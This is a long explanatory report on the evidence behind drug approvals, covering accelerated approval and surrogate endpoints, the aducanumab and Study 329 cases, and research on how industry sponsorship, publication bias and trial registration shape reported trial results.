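Follow-up trials have often been late. *Study: Half of confirmatory studies for accelerated approvals are late* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports an analysis in which 54% of 177 follow-up trials for accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and mid-2021 missed their deadlines. A government inspector found in 2022 that, of 104 approvals with unfinished trials, 35 had trials past their original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, the two main public insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials, according to Pink Sheet's *OIG Accelerated Approval Report Spotlights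 Financial Costs Ahead Of Congressional Debate*.

Even a completed trial may not show whether a drug helps patients live longer or better, because the FDA sometimes accepts a second surrogate as confirmation of the first. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, so at least nine conversions lacked evidence of either benefit. The agency had withdrawn 10 approvals, and 7 were still waiting for a decision.

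Liu and colleagues also examined all 48 conversions of cancer approvals granted from 2013 to 2023. The FDA based 19 on survival, 21 on the time before the cancer progressed and 7 on tumour shrinkage, with or without its duration. It granted the remaining one despite a negative confirmatory trial. Cliff said in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) that the agency gives up much of its leverage when it converts an approval, because it then has more difficulty getting further trials finished or withdrawing the drug.

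Many drugs never face this second test. In Kim and Prasad's sample, 21 of the 36 approvals based on surrogates were regular from the start. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that, over two decades, most approvals of cancer drugs for adults were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on a surrogate.

### The powers Congress added in 2022

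In late 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs and made companies report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year.

FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) explains how the agency would apply the first of these powers. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the trial must have a realistic completion date, have begun enrolling patients and be on track to finish on time. Other new guidance requires the drug's label to describe the uncertainty about its benefit, and states a preference for randomised over single-arm trials of cancer drugs.

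*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials finished sooner if they had begun before the drug received accelerated approval. But companies may start early with the drugs they trust most, so requiring an early start may not speed up other trials as much.

Withdrawals have also become more frequent. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the FDA withdrew 6 accelerated approvals for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then. Its first contested withdrawal under the new procedure, of the myeloma drug Pepaxto, took seven months, compared with 30 months for an earlier dispute over Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. On 30 September 2026, the agency withdrew the approval of Zepzelca for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy, because a confirmatory trial had not shown longer survival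 (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The FDA had granted that approval in 2020, so doctors could prescribe the drug for this use for six years.

Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* found 24 overdue confirmatory requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but one was almost five years late. These figures leave out trials that finished late, so they cannot show whether punctuality has improved since the earlier studies.

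### Aducanumab

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The company tested it in two large trials with the same design and stopped both in 2019, when an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. After more data came in, one trial showed a benefit at the high dose. On an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, patients on that dose declined 0.39 points (22%) less than those on placebo. In the other trial, patients on the high dose did no better than those on placebo.

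In November 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. In June 2021, the agency instead granted accelerated approval because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to slow the disease. Three advisers resigned. Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year. Medicare later restricted its coverage of such drugs because the link between amyloid and patients' health was uncertain.

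A surrogate normally stands in for clinical evidence that does not exist yet, but two large trials of aducanumab had already measured how patients fared. The drug lowered amyloid in both trials but slowed decline in only one, so the surrogate could not resolve the disagreement between them. The surrogate also did not measure side effects, and scans showed brain swelling or bleeding in about 40% of patients on the high dose.

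The FDA's belief about amyloid was plausible, though. Two later antibodies that remove it, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed decline in large trials, so aducanumab may also have worked to some extent. Biogen had until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial, but in 2024 it dropped the drug and ended the trial for what it called business reasons, so it is still not known whether aducanumab works.

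### What earlier access is worth

Waiting for proof also causes deaths if the drug works. Accelerated approval began as a response to AIDS, when patients were dying while trials ran. Kaltenboeck and colleagues credit it with early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia.

The amount of HIV in the blood is a good surrogate because the virus causes the disease, so a drug that suppresses it acts on the main cause of illness and death. An earlier surrogate, the count of immune cells that HIV destroys, was less dependable. In Concorde, a British and French trial published in 1994, immediate treatment with zidovudine kept these counts higher than deferred treatment, but survival after three years was no better (92% with immediate treatment and 94% with deferred).

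Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that early access gave about 179,000 older Medicare patients with cancer about 76,000 additional years of life. These patients received drugs under 90 accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020, before the FDA had converted them to regular approval or withdrawn them. The benefit was substantial, but three of the approvals produced 68% of it, and more than half of the patients took drugs with no demonstrated survival benefit. Medicare paid an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. When a prescription could have been for more than one use, Naci and colleagues assumed it was for one that prolonged survival, so they may have overestimated the gain.

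A small number of excellent drugs can justify the early-approval route, even though the typical drug does little. This supports approving promising drugs early, but it doesn't justify delays in their confirmatory trials.

### Stopping the clock

Even a trial that measures the right outcome can end before a benefit fades or a harm builds up. In the chronic disease trials that Ciani and colleagues studied, the median follow-up was 255 days for trials with a surrogate outcome and 730 days for those with a patient-relevant one.

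CLASS, a trial sponsored by the maker of celecoxib, shows how much the cut-off can affect a trial's result. It compared the drug with two older painkillers, ibuprofen and diclofenac, in about 8,000 patients with arthritis. The article published in 2000 reported the first six months, in which 11 patients on celecoxib and 20 on the older drugs had serious ulcer complications such as bleeding. But the protocols allowed for 12 to 15 months of treatment, and the company already had the later results when it submitted the article. Almost all the serious complications in the later months occurred in patients on celecoxib, and over the full period the drug had no significant advantage.

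The investigators had a reason for stopping at six months. Many patients had dropped out by then, and if those with stomach trouble had left the older drugs first, the patients still taking them would have been unusually resistant to ulcers. This is a real statistical problem, but the remedy was to publish both analyses and explain the difference, because someone who chooses a cut-off after seeing the results can easily choose the one that suits the sponsor.

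The VIGOR article left out three heart attacks because Merck stopped counting heart attacks about a month before it stopped counting stomach events.

### Adding outcomes together

A composite endpoint counts a patient who has any of several events. PARADIGM-HF, for example, used cardiovascular death or hospital admission for heart failure. If 2% of patients die and another 8% go into hospital, the composite has five times as many events as death alone, so a trial needs roughly a fifth as many patients to detect the same proportional effect.

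The combined figure can mislead when the events differ in importance and the drug affects only the mildest. In the DREAM trial, published in 2006, 5,269 people at high risk of diabetes received either the diabetes drug rosiglitazone or a placebo. The primary endpoint was diabetes or death, which occurred in 11.6% of people on the drug and 26.0% of those on placebo. Deaths were almost the same in both arms, at 1.1% and 1.3%, so nearly all of the benefit came from fewer diagnoses of diabetes. Doctors diagnose diabetes by measuring blood sugar, which rosiglitazone lowers directly, so the combined endpoint included a surrogate. European regulators took the drug off the market in 2010 because of its risks to the heart.

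Even at six months, the difference in serious ulcer complications in CLASS was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). It became significant (p = 0.02) when the investigators broadened the endpoint to include ulcers that caused symptoms but no complications, which raised the counts to 30 and 49. Those ulcers matter to patients, but the danger of these painkillers comes from the complications.

Readers can avoid being misled by a composite outcome if they look at each component separately. In PARADIGM-HF, cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions both fell by about a fifth, so the composite gave a fair summary.

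### Changing the endpoint after the fact

SmithKline Beecham's Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents with major depression, who took paroxetine, an older antidepressant or a placebo for eight weeks. The protocol named two primary endpoints. One was the change in total score on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression. The other was response, meaning a score that had fallen by at least half or reached 8 or less. Paroxetine did not do significantly better than placebo on either.

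The 2001 article nevertheless described paroxetine as effective for adolescents. It relied on four other measures, including "remission", defined as a score of 8 or less.

| Measure | Paroxetine (90 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response, as defined in the protocol | 60 (67%) | 48 (55%) | 0.11 |
| Remission | 57 (63%) | 40 (46%) | 0.02 |

Dropping half of the protocol's definition removed 3 patients from the paroxetine count and 8 from the placebo count, which was enough to turn a failure into a success.

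Researchers who later studied the company's documents counted at least 27 outcomes, of which 4 were positive. If paroxetine had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of four or more false positives at the 5% level would be about 4%. The actual chance would be higher because several of the measures overlapped, so false positives would tend to occur together.

The company's report stated that the investigators had chosen the extra measures before they knew who had received which drug. Le Noury and colleagues, who reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* (2015), found no document from the time that confirmed this. Using the original protocol and the patients' data, they found that Hamilton scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, which was not a significant difference. They also counted 11 patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour.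 The 2001 article had reported fewer, under the heading "emotional lability".

Some of these researchers were long-standing critics of the trial, and classifying psychiatric harms takes judgement. Their efficacy finding depends much less on judgement, because it uses the endpoints the sponsor had chosen. Registration now makes changed endpoints easier to spot, since anyone can compare the published ones with those recorded at the start.

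A regulator can also shift its attention to a different endpoint. Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, missed the primary endpoint of its confirmatory trial. Treated patients improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, compared with 1.9 on placebo. Some secondary measures, such as time to stand up, looked better, but Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that the investigators had not designed the trial to draw conclusions from them. The FDA still granted regular approval for patients who could walk. Parents and patient groups argued that these abilities mattered more to them than the total score. They may well be right, but then the sponsor should have made one of those abilities the primary endpoint before the trial began.

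## How far sponsorship shifts results, and through which channel

To estimate how much sponsorship changes results on average, researchers have to compare many trials with and without the drug maker's involvement. Cases such as VIGOR and Study 329 cannot provide that estimate, because they became famous for their faults. Researchers also have to account for the possibility that any difference they find arises because companies tend to test better drugs.

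### Favourable results in 75 studies

In 2017 Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, updated its review comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers. These compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The guideline *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* still relies on the review to summarize the subject.

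| Feature of the study | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

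If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable efficacy results, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 industry studies did. The risk ratio measures how often sponsors get a good result, but not how much better their drugs look. Nineteen papers measured the size of the effect, but they reported it too differently for the reviewers to combine the results.

Cochrane's standard checklist for bias did not explain the gap. Industry studies did as well as the others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes, and better on blinding. The reviewers concluded that industry studies have a bias the checklist cannot detect. That is plausible, because the checklist mainly covers whether investigators carried out their comparison properly. A trial can meet every item on it while comparing a new painkiller with a placebo instead of the cheap older pill.

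But the same gap could arise from unbiased trials if companies test better drugs. Suppose 53% of the drugs companies test work, compared with 40% of those universities test. If both groups' trials pass 80% of the working drugs and 5% of the useless ones, about 45% of company trials and 35% of university trials will succeed, a risk ratio of 1.28. Companies might well choose better drugs, since they lose money on failures.

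Comparing trials funded by rival drug companies removes some of this difficulty. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* summarises an earlier edition of the Cochrane review, in which conclusions were 5.9 times as likely to favour the tested drug when its maker funded the trial as when the comparator's maker did. The general skill and wealth of drug companies cannot explain this difference, because companies funded both groups of trials. However, each company may have funded only trials that it expected to favour its own drug.

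### Similar trials of the same treatment

A stricter method compares trials only within a meta-analysis, where they all test much the same treatment for the same condition. Researchers divide the treatment's odds ratio for a bad outcome in commercially funded trials by its odds ratio in the other trials. A result below 1 means the treatment looked better in the commercially funded trials.

*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies of this kind, with 2,725 trials. The overall figure was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.06), so there was no clear effect. In a planned comparison, the figure was 1.06 for studies that looked only at who paid and 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) for studies that looked at whether the funder could have influenced the trial.

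If a treatment lowers patients' risk of a bad outcome from 20% to 14.9% in independent trials, a ratio of 0.88 would make the treated patients' risk appear to be 13.3%. The treatment would then seem to prevent 6.7 bad outcomes per 100 patients instead of 5.1. Nejstgaard and colleagues called for confirmation because their results differed from those of earlier research.

A larger project, COMFIT, may provide better evidence. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues describe its database of 4,936 trials from 554 meta-analyses in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the data gave a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). In their *Annual Report 2025*, Cochrane Denmark & CEBMO expected the main results in 2026. One obstacle is that 35% of the trials did not report who funded them. Under the guideline *CONSORT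 2025 explanation and elaboration*, trial reports should now state the funder's exact role as well as its name, which researchers need to know to distinguish paying for a trial from influencing it.

Researchers have found no sponsorship effect in some fields. In *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, Naci, Dias and Ades (2014) analysed 183 trials of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. After adjusting for the statin and dose, they found similar reductions in cholesterol in company-funded trials and the others. A laboratory measures cholesterol in a blood sample, which leaves less room for judgement than a psychiatrist's rating of a patient's mood. Sponsors could still have chosen doses that favoured their own statins. If a company compared a high dose of its own statin with a low dose of a rival's, adjusting for dose would remove that advantage from the estimated effect of sponsorship.

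Other null results are harder to interpret. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found a ratio of 1.01 in cardiovascular trials, but companies had funded 88% of them, and the researchers acknowledged that they might have missed an effect because so few were independent. In surgery, five of the 11 studies listed in *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* linked industry funding to positive results and six did not.

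Evidence from trials that funders could influence suggests that funding affects results on average, though a company's name on a trial does not prove the result wrong. In *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, Roig-Loscertales (2026) uses a case study to argue that researchers should abandon the notion of funding bias altogether, but a single case cannot rule out an average effect across many trials.

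### The same pair of drugs under different funding

Psychiatrists have often tested the same two drugs against each other in several trials with different funders, so Oostrom could compare how each pair's results varied with the funding. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials that compared it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

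Oostrom extended this comparison to antidepressants and antipsychotics in general. She drew 509 published trials, containing 1,215 arms, from two large meta-analyses that had searched for every double-blind trial of these drugs. She counted an arm as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer had funded the trial, employed one of the authors, supplied the data or appeared in the authors' declared interests. Leaving out the arms that qualified only through declared interests changed her results little.

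Her main equation is

y_ij = α + β × Sponsor_ij + γ × X_ij + G_dp + ε_ij.

Here y_ij is the efficacy of arm i in trial j, measured against the placebo or, if there was none, against the least effective arm. Sponsor_ij is 1 if the arm is sponsored and 0 otherwise. X_ij covers the rating scale and the decade of publication, and ε_ij is the remaining variation. The important term is G_dp, a separate constant for each drug d within each pair of drugs p. It restricts the comparison to trials of the same pair, so Effexor's efficacy in a trial against Prozac is compared only with its efficacy in other trials against Prozac. The coefficient β is the sponsorship effect.

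Oostrom estimated β, the effect of sponsorship, at 0.17 standard deviations. The average efficacy was 0.35, so sponsorship made a drug look about 49% better. These standard deviations measure variation across trial arms rather than patients, so the estimate is not directly comparable to the effect sizes doctors usually see. Sponsorship raised an arm's chance of being the most effective in its trial by 28 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 39%. It raised the chance of a statistically significant result by 10 points, compared with an average of 24%.

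The effect varies a good deal with the trials compared.

| Trials compared | Sponsorship effect | Average efficacy | Effect as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.17 | 0.35 | 49% |
| Drug against placebo | 0.27 | 0.49 | 55% |
| Drug against drug | 0.12 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Pairs with at least one unsponsored trial | 0.16 | 0.41 | 39% |
| Pairs with industry-funded trials only | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |
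| All, weighted by number of patients | 0.10 | 0.30 | 33% |

The effect is largest where all the funding comes from industry, as one would expect if funding influences results. A university has no reason to favour either drug, but the incentive reverses when Wyeth pays for one trial and Eli Lilly for the next. Weighting trials by number of patients reduces the effect, which suggests that it is stronger in small trials. For antipsychotics alone, the estimate was 0.09 and not statistically significant. The cycle of winners that Heres and colleagues found in abstracts of schizophrenia trials is therefore only weakly visible in these data, which don't reflect what the trial authors chose to emphasise.

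Some of the individual comparisons rest on little data. In trials with a sponsor, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, compared with 31% of those on placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. Without a sponsor the difference was 2 points, so sponsorship appears to add 14. But Oostrom's *Online Appendix* shows that the unsponsored figure comes from a single arm. Amitriptyline looked slightly better without a sponsor. The overall estimate is more reliable than any single comparison, but its 95% confidence interval still runs from about 0.07 to 0.27.

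Timing might explain part of the gap. Companies run their trials earlier in a drug's life, and regulators approve drugs that have done well so far, some of them by luck. Later trials, often with other funders, would then find a smaller benefit from the drug even if everyone behaved properly. The sponsorship effect fell to 0.14 when Oostrom adjusted for the time since approval, and was also about 0.14 when she used only trials published after approval, so such luck probably accounts for no more than a fifth of the unadjusted effect.

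She also found a larger effect for drugs that were among the first in their class and for those with more prescriptions in the years after approval. Larger markets give companies more reason to seek good results, but good results may also have led to more prescriptions.

### What trial design explains

Oostrom then asked whether sponsors had designed their trials to suit their drugs. She estimated how the results for each drug varied with the number of patients, the length of the trial, the dose, and the patients' age, sex, initial severity of illness and dropout rate. She used these estimates to predict the result of every arm. If sponsors had chosen favourable conditions, their arms would have had better predicted results.

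The predicted advantage was 0.006 standard deviations, or about 4% of the sponsorship effect. The confidence interval for that percentage runs from −38% to 45%, so these features might explain almost half of the effect or might have worked against the sponsors. Dose was missing for 23% of arms and the share of women for 45%. Oostrom replaced missing values with averages, which makes any influence of these features harder to detect.

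More importantly, the 4% leaves out most of the choices that can bias a trial. Oostrom used the same outcome from each antidepressant trial, the share of patients whose depression score had fallen by at least half after about eight weeks. If a sponsor switched to a more flattering endpoint, as in Study 329, the switch would not improve its drug's result in her data. She also could not observe how quickly doctors raised the dose, whether patients had already failed to respond to one of the drugs, or how closely staff monitored them.

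Oostrom's method also excludes the effect of comparator choice, because it compares trials only when they test the same two treatments. In the appendix, she holds the sponsor's drug fixed and lets the comparator vary. Comparators in sponsored trials were 0.13 standard deviations less effective than those in unsponsored trials, judged by their results in other trials. Some of that difference may come from placebo trials, which the FDA recommends for new antidepressants. It is also unclear how much the weaker comparators improved sponsors' results, since the overall gap in relative efficacy rose only from 0.171 to 0.177 when the comparator could vary.

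Her results therefore do not support the idea that, in psychiatric trials, companies gain mainly by adjusting doses or recruiting younger patients, but they do not show that trial design is harmless. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) examined trials in three leading medical journals without holding the endpoint fixed. Trials with for-profit funding had more favourable outcomes, mainly because of drug trials that used surrogate endpoints.

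### Trials that never reached a journal

Oostrom attributes most of the effect to publication bias. Among sponsored arms, a result one standard deviation better was associated with a 15 percentage point higher chance of publication. Among unsponsored arms, the difference was 3 percentage points, which was not significantly different from zero. In the 77 unpublished trials for which she had data, the sponsorship effect was negative, as one would expect if companies had published the trials their drugs won and withheld many of those they lost.

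To find out how much of the effect this explains, she needed to know how many trials were missing. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in her data, which suggests that about four trials took place for each one she could see. She then added copies of the 77 unpublished trials to her data to represent the missing ones.

| Assumption | Fall in the sponsorship effect |
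|---|---|
| Only the 77 known unpublished trials are missing | 20% |
| Each of the 77 represents four trials | About 50% |
| The whole sample contains only one in four of the trials conducted | About 90% |

For the last row, Oostrom had to count each of the 77 unpublished trials 19 times, to represent nearly 1,500. The estimate assumes that the trials nobody has seen resemble the ones that came to light. The unseen trials could be worse, if companies guard their most embarrassing results most closely, or they could be harmless projects that ended for lack of patients. The estimate also applies a 2006–2010 rate of missing results to trials from as early as the 1970s.

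The FDA's files are more complete than the published record, because a company seeking approval must give the agency the results of all its phase 2 and phase 3 trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the files on 12 antidepressants with the medical literature.

| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
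|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published report would have seen positive results reported for 48 of 51 trials (94%), when the true figure was 38 of 74 (51%). The drugs' average effect looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

Publishing every trial would not have removed the distortion. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that all the fluoxetine trials in the files appeared in journals, but that the drug's effect was still about 10% smaller in the FDA's data. The journal articles had reported some analyses selectively. For sertraline, 60% of the trials had unpublished results.

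The 2008 study could not establish whether companies had failed to submit their negative trials or journals had rejected them. Oostrom's data suggest that the companies had failed to submit them, since unsponsored trials were published at about the same rate whatever their results.

The FDA comparison also provides a rough check on Oostrom's estimates. In the older antidepressant trials, the average effect was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so selective reporting made up about 24% of the published effect. Oostrom found that sponsorship accounted for about 55% of the average efficacy in placebo comparisons. If the two figures are comparable, selective reporting explains a little under half of the sponsorship effect, which is closer to her 50% scenario than to her 90% one. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA's files cover trials before approval, while most of Oostrom's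 trials came after it, when companies no longer had to hand over everything.

Publication bias mainly misleads people who depend on journals. *In the Literature* (2009) points out that FDA reviewers have the full data, while the doctors who prescribe the drugs do not. Oostrom calculates that removing the sponsorship effect would lower the share of drugs approved from 77% to 70%, or about two of the 30 in her sample. But if most of the effect comes from unpublished trials, which the FDA sees, approvals should fall by less. Her estimate that prescriptions would fall by 8 to 18% is less open to this objection, though it would be too high if doctors already give less weight to company trials.

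Companies also select between phases, with better reason, by dropping drugs that do badly in phase 2. In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) examined the p-values that sponsors had reported to the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Significant results were more common in phase 3 than in phase 2. Dropping weak drugs explained almost all of the increase for large companies but only part of it for small ones, whose phase 3 results also showed a jump at the significance threshold. A small firm may depend on a single drug, so it has more to lose from a result that just misses significance.

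### What registration changed

Registering trials publicly before patients enrol addresses hidden repetition, because others can then count a sponsor's attempts. The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, but few sponsors used it at first. Then the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would publish trials starting on or after 1 July 2005 only if investigators had registered them before enrolling patients. Investigators had until 13 September to register trials already under way. Registrations rose by 73% in five months.

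Registering a trial makes its existence public but not its results. In 2007 Congress required sponsors of many trials to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to post results within a year of collecting the last data on the primary endpoint.

Reporting has improved since then. In an update of the earlier study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies had accurately published all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of negative trials for the older drugs. The gap between the journals' average effect and the FDA's fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The researchers found no reporting bias for the two drugs approved in 2013.

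The remaining problems came from the other two drugs. Vilazodone had seven trials, and only the two that succeeded appeared in journals. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of succeeding in each trial, it has a 0.06% chance of succeeding in two out of two, but a 1.2% chance of succeeding in at least two out of seven. A doctor who knew only about the two published trials would therefore think the evidence much stronger than it was. The company published two failed trials of desvenlafaxine only as a combined analysis, which handled dropouts differently and so made the pooled result significant. The article did not report that each trial had failed on its own until the fifth page of its results.

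The company behind vilazodone has a partial defence, because three of the five failed trials tested no dose above 20 mg, while the two successful ones used 40 mg. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap between journals and FDA files almost disappeared for the four drugs combined. But the FDA decides which doses to approve partly by which ones succeeded, so excluding the other doses also removes some of the failures. Including those doses probably overstates the remaining bias, and excluding them probably understates it.

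Oostrom found a similar improvement, with a sponsorship effect of 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 and 0.07 in later ones. Among registered trials the effect was close to zero, though these made up only 12% of the arms and the difference from unregistered trials was only marginally significant. Registration probably explains some of the decline, but journals, companies and the law were all changing at the same time. Part of the decline also came too early for the 2005 rule to have caused it, since leaving out trials from before 1991 reduces the effect in her whole sample from 0.17 to 0.10.

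The sponsorship effect, as Oostrom defines it, could shrink without sponsors choosing fairer comparators. A company can register a trial against a weak comparator, follow the protocol exactly and publish every result on time.

Compliance with registration and reporting rules has been poor. Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half of sponsors report their results as the 2007 law requires, and notes that the government had imposed no fines by 2020. Two years later, Turner and colleagues put the fines it could have collected at more than $5 billion. They also cite another group's finding that many journals that officially require registration still publish trials registered late or not at all.

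Turner and colleagues favour the Registered Reports format, in which a journal reviews the research question and methods and provisionally decides whether to publish before the study begins. A sponsor would then have less reason to leave a failed trial unpublished, and reviewers could object to a weak comparator before the trial began. More than 300 journals offered the format by late 2021, but few major medical journals did.

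## What regulators and payers do about sponsor-designed trials

Registration lets outsiders count a sponsor's trials, but the sponsor still designs them. Regulators and payers can challenge the design at several points, from the first draft of the protocol to the negotiation over the drug's price. Suppose a company has finished phase 2 with a new schizophrenia drug and now wants to compare it with an older one in a large phase 3 trial. At each of these points, the company gives up some but not all of its control over the trial.

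### Agreeing on the protocol

The company takes its phase 2 results and its plans to an end-of-phase-2 meeting, where FDA staff give advice on the design. A company that wants a firmer answer can request a special protocol assessment, which Congress introduced in 1997. According to the FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment*, an agreement means the agency accepts critical elements of the protocol, such as the entry criteria, dose, endpoints and planned analyses.

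Once the trial has begun, the company cannot change the agreement alone, and the FDA can do so only if the head of its reviewing division finds a "substantial scientific issue" that is essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. The company therefore cannot switch endpoints on its own, the way SmithKline Beecham did in Study 329. But the FDA also loses some of its freedom to object later to a design it has accepted, which benefits a sponsor whose test is lenient.

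CenterWatch's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Special Protocol Assessments* reports that the FDA had rescinded fewer than 1% of more than 1,000 special protocol assessment agreements since 1997. The low rate shows that the FDA honors these agreements, but not that the trial designs were good. A company that fails to get an agreement can still start the trial.

The FDA rarely reverses a special protocol assessment agreement, but companies worry when it does. Each reversal makes such agreements less valuable, especially when the trial is nearly complete, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty*. In 2013 the FDA rescinded its agreement for ANCHOR, a trial in which Amarin had tested whether its fish-oil drug Vascepa lowered triglycerides, a type of blood fat, in patients already taking statins. The drug did lower them,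 but lowering triglycerides had not prevented heart attacks in trials of other drugs, and the agency no longer accepted triglyceride levels as a surrogate for heart attack risk.

Amarin then had to wait for REDUCE-IT, a trial that counted heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 8,179 patients. Over about five years, 17.2% of patients on the drug had such an event, compared with 22.0% on placebo, and in 2019 the FDA approved the wider use. If the benefit is real, the reversal delayed a useful treatment by six years. But the placebo was mineral oil, and harmful cholesterol rose in the patients who took it. FDA reviewers thought this could explain only a small part of the difference, but some cardiologists still disagree. Even a trial that counts the right events can leave a dispute about its comparator.

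### Controls, margins and the exact question

Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan share guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose members also include drug industry associations. Its guideline on control groups, E10, covers several faults that Heres and colleagues found in schizophrenia trials. It warns against giving the rival drug at too low or too high a dose, and against enrolling many patients whom that drug has already failed to help.

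E10 does not require a company to compare its drug with the best existing treatment. Under American law, a company must show that its drug works, but not that it is better than the alternatives, so the company with the schizophrenia drug could still choose a placebo.

If a company chooses a non-inferiority trial, FDA guidance from 2016 limits the margin by which its drug may be worse than the older one. The company first estimates how much better than placebo the older drug is, normally using the cautious end of the confidence interval. It then sets a margin that preserves a good part of that benefit, often half. If earlier trials put the benefit at 10 points on the PANSS scale, with an interval from 8 to 12, the margin would be half of 8, or 4 points.

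In the earlier example, a drug with half the older drug's effect passed the 10-point margin 71% of the time. With a 4-point margin and enough patients to give a drug as good as the older one a 90% chance of passing, the weaker drug would pass less than 1% of the time. That trial would need about 525 patients per arm, compared with 85 for the 10-point margin. The calculation assumes that the older drug works as well in the new trial as it did before, which it wouldn't if its dose were too low.

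E9(R1), an addition to another ICH guideline, requires the company to define its estimand, the exact treatment effect it wants to measure, including how to count patients who stop taking the drug. Suppose each arm has 100 patients. On the new drug, 70 continue treatment and 42 of them respond, while 30 stop and 6 of those recover on another treatment. On placebo, 90 continue and 36 of them respond, while 10 stop and 2 of those recover.

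| Question | New drug | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many respond, whatever treatment they end up taking? | 48% | 38% | 10 points |
| How many respond without stopping the assigned treatment? | 42% | 36% | 6 points |
| How many would respond if nobody stopped? | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The last row depends on the untestable assumption that patients who stopped would have responded as often as those who continued. A company that chose among the three after seeing the data could triple the reported benefit without altering any records. Under E9(R1), it has to choose beforehand and give reasons, but it can still propose the question that makes its drug look best.

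### Comparing doses of a cancer drug

Cancer researchers traditionally raised the dose until too many patients had intolerable side effects, then tested the highest dose that patients could bear. That made sense for chemotherapy, where a higher dose usually killed more cancer cells. With newer drugs that block a particular molecule, the benefit often levels off at a lower dose. Through Project Optimus, which began in 2021, the FDA asks companies to compare doses of a cancer drug, preferably by randomising patients, before they seek approval.

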